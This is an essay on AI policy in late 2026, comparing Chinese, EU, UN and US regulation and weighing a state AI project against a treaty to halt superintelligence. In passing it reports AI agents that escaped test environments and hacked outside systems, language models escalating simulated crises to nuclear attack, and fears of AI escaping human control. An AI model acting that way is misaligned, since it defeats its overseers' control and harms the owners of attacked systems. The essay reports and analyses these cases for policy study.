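These rules responded mainly to the hazard of public disorder and criticism of the Communist Party. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China dismissed them as fearmongering.

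The regulators' attention has since widened. A Chinese safety framework issued in September names loss of control as a risk. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation for dialogue on AI safety, praised the framework in an interview with Zhang (2026), *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* Earlier versions of the framework were guidance, not law.

### The promises and warnings of November 2026

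On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *China to Speed Up Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the country still has no single national law on AI. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), officials want the law to cover data, computing power and algorithms, and plan safety standards that apply from development onward. They gave no date. There is reason for caution, because the government put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and later took it off.

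Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a much starker warning. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The article also warned that military systems leave commanders less time to decide and that a software error could quickly escalate a conflict.

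Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But only one sentence of the long essay is about the threat to survival. Most of it is about unequal access to AI, slow and scattered international bodies, and American export controls. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. Some readers think the essay expresses the journal's own view rather than a new policy. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the process Qing Yuan fears.

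China's budgets and laws show strong alarm about rivals and public disorder. Its alarm about losing control of AI is newer and appears mostly in statements.

### Regulating at home while building for the army

China regulates AI and develops it for military use at the same time, with little conflict between the two. Its generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't require an assessment when a company tests a model internally, and they don't cover a model used to plan military exercises. The United States similarly regulated aviation in 1926 and atomic energy in 1946 while developing both for military use.

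This works because the rules govern what an AI product may do in public, while the PLA wants the underlying capability. If the new law tried to prevent loss of control by limiting how capable a model could become, or by making developers prove that they could control a model before training a larger one, it would also restrict the models that the PLA takes from industry. Officials would then have to exempt military work or accept slower military development, a choice they have not yet faced.

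### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's rules are broader. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a law on particular uses of AI such as sorting job applications. Legislators then added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In late 2023, France and Germany, which both had promising AI companies, tried to replace most of those duties with self-regulation, but settled for lighter duties. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

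All developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

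Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. It would therefore cross the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations if it were trained on about 16 trillion tokens, which is 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion). Several developers had used more than that by 2025. The law therefore applies to Chinese as well as American developers that offer such models in Europe.

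The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million, whereas the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Their argument is strong if the agents ran on unreleased models, but much weaker if the models were already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are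 right, the European rules have a serious gap, since the 2026 incidents showed that a model can do harm before it goes on sale.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were late, and European leaders also worried about falling behind American and Chinese companies. Commercial rivalry can evidently weaken safety rules even when military concerns play no part. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so legislators were still willing to add rules against harms that voters could easily understand.

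### Europe's military exemption and defence funding

The AI Act does not apply to AI made or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which were unlikely to give the Commission a say over their weapons. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, the Act's duties cover the civilian product, but a version made only for the army is exempt. This distinction already matters in practice, since France announced an agreement in January 2026 to give its forces access to models from the French company Mistral.

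European military funding for AI is growing from a low base. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly €1 billion a year for all defence research, and AI receives only part of it. In 2025 the EU also created a €150 billion loan scheme for buying weapons. Governments can use the loans to buy AI, but most of the money will probably go on missiles, ammunition and other equipment. By comparison, Zhou puts the EU's fund for very large civilian AI data centres at €20 billion.

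By law, the defence fund cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without meaningful human control over the choice of target, though it can pay for defences against them. Such a binding limit is unusual in a military programme, but member states such as France or Poland can still pay for these weapons from their own budgets.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI together, and their emphasis has changed quickly. In November 2023, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the EU and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not commit to limiting AI, but Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and the summit led to a regular scientific report on the risks.

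At the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025, investment got far more attention than safety. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was mainly about economic development and wider access. Its declaration required little of the countries that signed it, which helps explain why both the United States and China did.

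The United Nations has taken up some of the work that the summits dropped. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI and set up a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel may study only non-military AI, and the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing its members. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, which Qing Yuan presents as a response to the wishes of poorer countries.

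### Talks between the United States and China

Direct talks between the United States and China went further in late 2026 than the summits had. In 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline of 1963. It also quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had announced that the leaders agreed on the new term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

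Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower. If a drone picks out a truck and destroys it, that involves a military decision, but few people would call it a major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

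The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Xi gives up little by taking this position as long as Trump refuses, so it is hard to know what limits Xi would accept.

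The incident channel is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. They suggest it may be too early for arms control on AI, partly because there is no AI equivalent of the instruments that inspectors used on missiles. Researchers who study a model's internal workings do not yet have methods that other experts would accept as proof of what the model is doing.

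Experiments provide some support for keeping people involved. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not prevent it. A simulated crisis is a poor substitute for a real one, but testing the models in a real crisis would be too dangerous.

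### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments ended a week of UN talks in Geneva on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers, and had first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, while Russia had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings by objecting to the rules of procedure. The governments eventually agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding.

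ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a failed earlier proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start negotiating a rulebook. All 128 members of the convention must agree to any text. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result of the talks a significant achievement. One diplomat who wanted new laws found it "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. The governments now have a deadline, but the countries that least want a binding treaty can still block one.

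In these talks, China has since 2018 supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it has described them as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched and that kill indiscriminately. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

Countries that want more could negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners and willing governments negotiated a strong treaty on anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those countries might still make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to build them. Armed drones that may be able to choose their own targets have already appeared in a few conflicts.

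### How the United States compares

The five questions asked about the older technologies give a rough comparison. "First binding limit" here means a limit on the technology's hazards and excludes export controls.

| | China | European Union | UN talks on autonomous weapons | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | AlphaGo, 2016; ChatGPT, 2022 | Risky uses of AI; ChatGPT, 2022 | Campaigns against "killer robots" | China's progress; ChatGPT, 2022 |
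| Military programme | Expanded from 2017 | Joint fund from 2021, plus members' own | Members' own | Running for decades |
| First binding limit | 2022 for algorithms, 2023 for chatbots | 2025 for general-purpose models | None after 12 years | State laws from 2026; no federal safety law |
| Known military spending | At least $1.6 billion a year on AI (2020 estimate) | About €1 billion a year on all joint defence research | Not applicable | $1.8 billion requested for AI in fiscal 2025 |
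| Has the limit held? | Largely, for public chatbots | Too early to tell | Not applicable | Too early to tell |

China and Europe treat their armed forces much as the United States does. China's chatbot rules and the EU's AI Act don't cover military AI, and the UN gave its new scientific panel no authority to study it. The United States, China and Europe all buy or borrow much of their military AI from private companies, and none is known to have started a crash programme to build its own frontier models. The United States is also typical in loosening or delaying rules when officials fear falling behind, as the Europeans did in July.

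The United States is unusual in having no national law on the hazards of AI. China had binding rules within nine months of ChatGPT's release and the EU within three years, although China already had a censorship system to build on and the EU had a bill in progress. The United States also relies much more on export controls, partly because American companies design the best AI chips, while the EU has few comparable products to withhold. It also has more to lose from regulation than Europe does, because most of the companies that the European rules restrict are American.

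## Do the precedents point to a state AI project, a treaty or neither?

In December 2026, companies build frontier AI, governments buy it, and no treaty limits it. People who expect this to change usually argue from history, and the nuclear age alone produced both a crash programme and a series of treaties. The weight each precedent deserves depends on whether the conditions behind it hold for AI.

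### What an analogy can show

Critics of nuclear comparisons point out that AI is software, that companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but finds many of the comparisons useful anyway. Ideas such as deterrence help analysts describe exactly how competition over AI differs from competition over bombs, and past failures show what to avoid. For instance, the Soviet Union saw the American plan of 1946 as an attempt to lock in an American lead, and China would probably see a similar plan for AI the same way.

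This is a good defence of analogies as an aid to thinking, but a weak reason to trust predictions based on them. There is only one history to draw on, and researchers choose which part of it to compare with the present. Hatz notes that early studies mostly used the 1940s as their comparison, while later ones used treaties and inspections. She suggests the best comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

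In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina warned that people who call for a new Manhattan Project also gain credibility from the comparison with a famous success. They argued that the original had settled science, a clear goal, experts gathered in one place, almost unlimited money and a terrifying enemy, and that AI had none of these.

Seven years later, their point about money no longer holds, because four technology companies planned to spend a far larger share of the economy in 2026 than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. The science has also advanced. Developers still cannot fully explain how their models work, but their methods keep producing more capable ones. The goal is still as vague, because officials have no agreed test for whether a laboratory has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas everyone at the first atomic test in 1945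 knew that the bomb worked. The experts work for rival companies, and the United States and China are not at war.

Martin and Halina did see one strong similarity, which is that the people who build a powerful technology seldom decide how governments use it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports their point, although the company could at least refuse to sell.

### How AI compares on six conditions

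Companies own nearly all frontier AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that wanted a monopoly would have to take the technology from its owners. General Groves did not have this problem in 1942, because nobody owned a plant for making bomb material.

**Military and civilian uses.** A power station can run without the highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, so inspectors can look for enrichment beyond what a power station requires. Klyman and Piliero see no comparable way to separate military from civilian AI, because a model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI therefore seems to fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where they think the prospects for limits are worst.

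Vermeer thinks the nuclear model will be of limited use for AI unless inspectors have a physical equivalent of uranium to monitor. Advanced chips are the best candidate because few companies can make them, and in 2024 the United States and China had more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and a thief can copy a trained model's weights onto ordinary storage. Given what happened with encryption, Vermeer warns policymakers against any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or weights.

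Advanced AI can spread quickly because Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are close to the best American ones. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that American companies already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. Its foreword compares the models to the Chinese network equipment that small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with a little further training.

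*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists weapons that superintelligence might make possible, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, ways to find hidden submarines, and a missile defence that works. The last two could remove countries' ability to retaliate, which had made nuclear treaties acceptable. Governments seldom give up a weapon they expect to be this decisive, though nobody knows whether AI will produce any of these.

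The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did nothing comparable to Hiroshima, but a visible disaster can change policy without killing many people. Nuclear fallout changed policy when it reached the milk supply. An AI accident would probably have a similar effect if it reached ordinary households and left little doubt about the cause.

| Condition | Closest precedent | What it favours now |
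|---|---|---|
| Companies own the technology | Electricity, commercial encryption | Companies build, governments buy |
| Military and civilian uses overlap | Spacecraft in the 1970s | No treaty on military AI |
| Inspectors could count chips but not copies of weights | Uranium for chips, encryption for weights | Limits on training, if they come soon |
| Models spread within months | Encryption | No lasting monopoly |
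| Officials expect great military value | The hydrogen bomb | A state project |
| No disaster has reached most voters | Nuclear testing before 1954 | No treaty yet |

Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on the AI system. The nuclear model may suit systems that are dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can control, while the internet's looser arrangements may suit systems with little risk. This is sensible, but a system may not stay in one category. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $12 million in four years. Rules designed for a few giant companies would then have to cover thousands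 of smaller ones.

### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thinks the American government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not people want it to, because officials will not leave the most powerful weapon in the world to a start-up.

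He thinks the companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He does not expect soldiers to seize the laboratories. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous data centre. Private companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build airliners.

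Much of his case is about theft. Anyone who steals the weights of a superintelligent model has the model itself, so a laboratory with poor security would in effect be developing it for China too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says it is almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American laboratory, but also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

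Aschenbrenner also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. Suppose AI is improving itself quickly, tests of whether it is under control give unclear results, and spies report that China has stolen the previous version. Someone has to decide that week whether to pause development for three months. He would rather give this decision to an elected government with a chain of command than to a company's chief executive, although he admits the government might handle it badly.

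The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea that November, making a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI the first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the Pentagon give their orders its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them first. The commission therefore wanted the state to fund and speed up private work, and did not ask for a new government laboratory like Los Alamos.

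In February 2025 Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but two years after the commission's report no such programme is on the public record. The report also offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. This matters because the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up of the 1960s both began with exaggerated fears of what a rival was doing.

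There are good replies to each of Aschenbrenner's arguments. On theft, Hatz reviews a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got into Los Alamos. Ord expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak about as quickly even with that level of security, which would leave the leader very little time to work on safety. A government could probably protect model weights better than a company can, but ideas that can be explained in a conversation would be much harder to protect.

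A state project would take power from a few executives and give it to a few officials, who would both build the technology and judge whether it was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of a government-run project, so even a study that assumes such a project treats safety as something officials would have to add.

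The broadest objection is that the state rarely needs to own what its army depends on. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), Tabarrok points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and still supply most of it. He says much the same of steel, explosives and computing. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than the internet. They therefore disagree about whether superintelligence will be a weapon or a component of thousands of products, and it could easily be both.

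Some supporters of a state AI project dislike the Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme because it involved the whole of society. But Apollo had a clear endpoint, and people could watch the landing on television, whereas a government could reach AGI without noticing or declare that it had reached it without convincing anyone.

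A state project would become more likely if China clearly overtook the American companies, or if investigators proved that it had stolen a frontier model. Alarm alone might not be enough, since Einstein's warning led to a crash programme only after the British supplied a believable plan. The equivalent today would be a detailed case that the government could build something the companies could not.

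The state could also get involved if AI companies could no longer raise enough money. A president who thought AI decisive might rescue them and demand control in return. The state did not get involved this way in any of the older cases. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recounts that in November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested federal loan guarantees to help pay for AI infrastructure, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected the idea.

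### Whether rivals would allow it

Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that in 2021 urged the United States to spend far more on AI, but in 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They imagine a compound in the American desert, easy to see from a satellite and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. They say China would have reason to stop it, because the United States might dominate China permanently if the project succeeded, and China would suffer too if the Americans lost control of their AI.

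Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage. A state could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack a data centre's cooling system or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Putting the data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars and still not keep out spies.

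They think this standoff already exists but must be maintained. In their view, governments should state what they would attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid panic. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a state values winning the race at 10, having its project wrecked at −2, and not trying at 0. If rivals would wreck the project in time with probability *q*, trying is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, so the state should go ahead unless *q* is above 83%. If the sabotage would lead to a war, and the state valued that outcome at −10, the threshold would fall to 50%. A nuclear threat can deter even if the other side will probably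 not carry it out, because the loss would be so large, but a threat to damage some computers has to be very reliable or carry a risk of war.

Timing is also harder than in nuclear deterrence, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while a saboteur has to act before the AI exists and guess how close it is. Governments have guessed badly before, about Soviet missiles in the 1950s and Iraqi weapons in 2003. A government that overestimated its rival might start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

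It is also unclear why the threat should apply only to a state project. China would have as much reason to fear superintelligence from a private American company as from the Energy Department. The main difference might be that the government would state the purpose of a crash programme more openly than a company would.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack before it is ready. An AI that powerful would also be hard for its makers to control, and whoever did control it might escape democratic checks. They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the other, a situation game theorists call a Stag Hunt.

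The argument's weakness is that officials may accept only half of it. A president could believe both that superintelligence would win a war and that American engineers could control it. He would then see the choice as more like a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a Chinese leader who knew this would be unwise to hold back. The argument should become more persuasive if developers keep reporting failures of control, but those reports have to convince both governments.

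### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher's group published a complete draft of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify such a treaty.

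The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still make narrow systems such as software for self-driving cars.

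To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's advanced chips and supervise them. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to track down the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have physical access to them.

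The draft sets the number so low that a small unmonitored group of chips could not break the ban quickly. If each H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them do about 8 × 10¹⁵ and would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

But better methods would undermine the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today will take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer will no longer need permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

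This is the most intrusive part of the plan and perhaps the least reliable, because a programmer might have a useful idea without the laboratory a biologist needs for a banned experiment. The restrictions would also face legal trouble in the United States, where a panel of judges once ruled that limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech. Scher and colleagues reply that the government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom much more than the treaty would.

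Hendrycks and colleagues, writing before the draft appeared, gave two reasons to doubt that any halt would work. Armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would assume that the other was cheating. The draft's detailed verification plan answers the second objection better than the first. A government that wanted a decisive weapon might still refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

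A country could also leave the treaty, and because the draft lets countries keep their chips, it might be able to train a dangerous model before others could react. Scher and colleagues considered a version that would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, which could delay the danger by a decade or more. They chose the milder version because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and seems easier to accept politically.

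The plan would give the United States and China a lot of power over everyone else. They would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt their projects if they kept working towards superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal too, but its members gave up a weapon most of them did not have. A country that joined the AI treaty would give up improvements to a technology that its hospitals, schools and companies already use. In return it would get security and access to computing for permitted uses.

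Scher and colleagues concede that no government was close to accepting this in 2025. President Trump's opposition to global rules in November 2026 suggests that his government still isn't. But Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build confidence, such as the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September.

Narrower agreements are more likely. Klyman and Piliero propose limiting what governments do with AI rather than the technology itself, as the superpowers did in 1972 by agreeing on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. A similar agreement could require each country to warn the other before a large training run. Klyman and Piliero also suggest sharing safety technology, as they say the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. However, Hatz cites research that found such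 exchanges depend heavily on trust when the technology is complex, because each side may have to reveal how its systems work.

The 1963 test ban suggests what would help a larger AI treaty. Fallout made voters afraid of testing itself, the Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders, and governments had ways to detect tests from a distance. An AI accident that harmed people in both countries might frighten voters and leaders too, but researchers would also need to have already found a way to monitor chips without exposing everything else the chips were doing. Otherwise, negotiators could leave out whatever they could not check, as their predecessors did in 1963.

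A treaty would probably also be more likely if neither country could expect to win. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and that a broad agreement on AI will have to wait for a similar understanding of mutual vulnerability. If so, a Chinese model that matched the best American one could make a state project more likely if American officials thought they could get ahead again, or a treaty more likely if they didn't.

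### Companies build and the state controls access

Writing in March 2026, Grogan expects companies to keep developing AI, without a state takeover or a halt, while the government decides which of them may supply its armed forces and on what terms. Commercial and secret military AI would then diverge, as the public internet and the government's classified networks did.

Grogan's best evidence is a deal that OpenAI announced with the Pentagon on 28 February, as the government was excluding Anthropic. The deal ruled out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons, nearly the same two limits that Anthropic had insisted on. Grogan concludes that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier that kept the right to change or withdraw its service. The rule about suppliers in Trump's June memorandum supports this conclusion. But the deal also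 fits a federal judge's finding that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its views.

The government can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which it can run on its own computers and retrain on secret data. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. Grogan thinks openness can give a state more control, because nobody can take back a model that the state already holds. This argument is persuasive for a government's own use of AI, but openness gives every other government the same control.

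Grogan's claim that governments have brought every technology that changed the balance of power under their authority in national security work is less convincing. It is almost true by definition, since a government usually decides what its own army uses, and it is weak evidence that a government can control what everyone else does. Grogan lists encryption as an example, but in 2000 the American government gave up most of its attempt to keep strong encryption from foreigners.

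Grogan also argued that models were becoming cheap, interchangeable goods and that their makers' valuations could not last. Anthropic went public eight months later at a value of $1.3 trillion. Investors may be wrong, but the leading companies evidently have more bargaining power than suppliers of interchangeable goods would.

This bargaining power is the arrangement's main weakness as a way to manage hazards. The government can refuse to buy a model it considers unsafe, but it will hesitate if that model is the best one and a rival has something similar. It also has no influence as a buyer over companies that sell it nothing, including most developers of the Chinese models that American companies already use.

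This path needs no dramatic event, because it is close to what the United States is already doing. It would become more secure if Congress gave a regulator the power to block dangerous models and left development to the companies. Early aviation is the best precedent, since the government licensed and bought aircraft without taking over the factories. But if officials decided that the models themselves had become too dangerous, they would need powers closer to those in the Atomic Energy Act.

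### What people predicted

Aschenbrenner's forecast is specific enough to test. In 2024 he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 as officials saw AI do frightening things in demonstrations, perhaps hacking critical systems without help. He expected a government project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

Mythos and the escaped agents have largely proved him right about the demonstrations, but the response so far has not been the one he predicted. His prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true. He also defined the project so loosely that a large enough set of Pentagon contracts might count, which makes it harder to say what would prove him wrong.

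Prediction markets have been little help. In November 2024, readers of *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online post about the commission's proposal, found a market on whether the United States would start such a project. Few people had traded in it, so its price would have been weak evidence.

Expert surveys have more participants, but the ones that Scher and colleagues cite are about danger and include little about politics. In 2023, 38% of the researchers who answered one survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A high estimate of the risk may be a reason to want a treaty, but it is much weaker evidence that governments will sign one. Many of the physicists who feared an arms race in 1945 were right about the danger and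 still could not prevent it.
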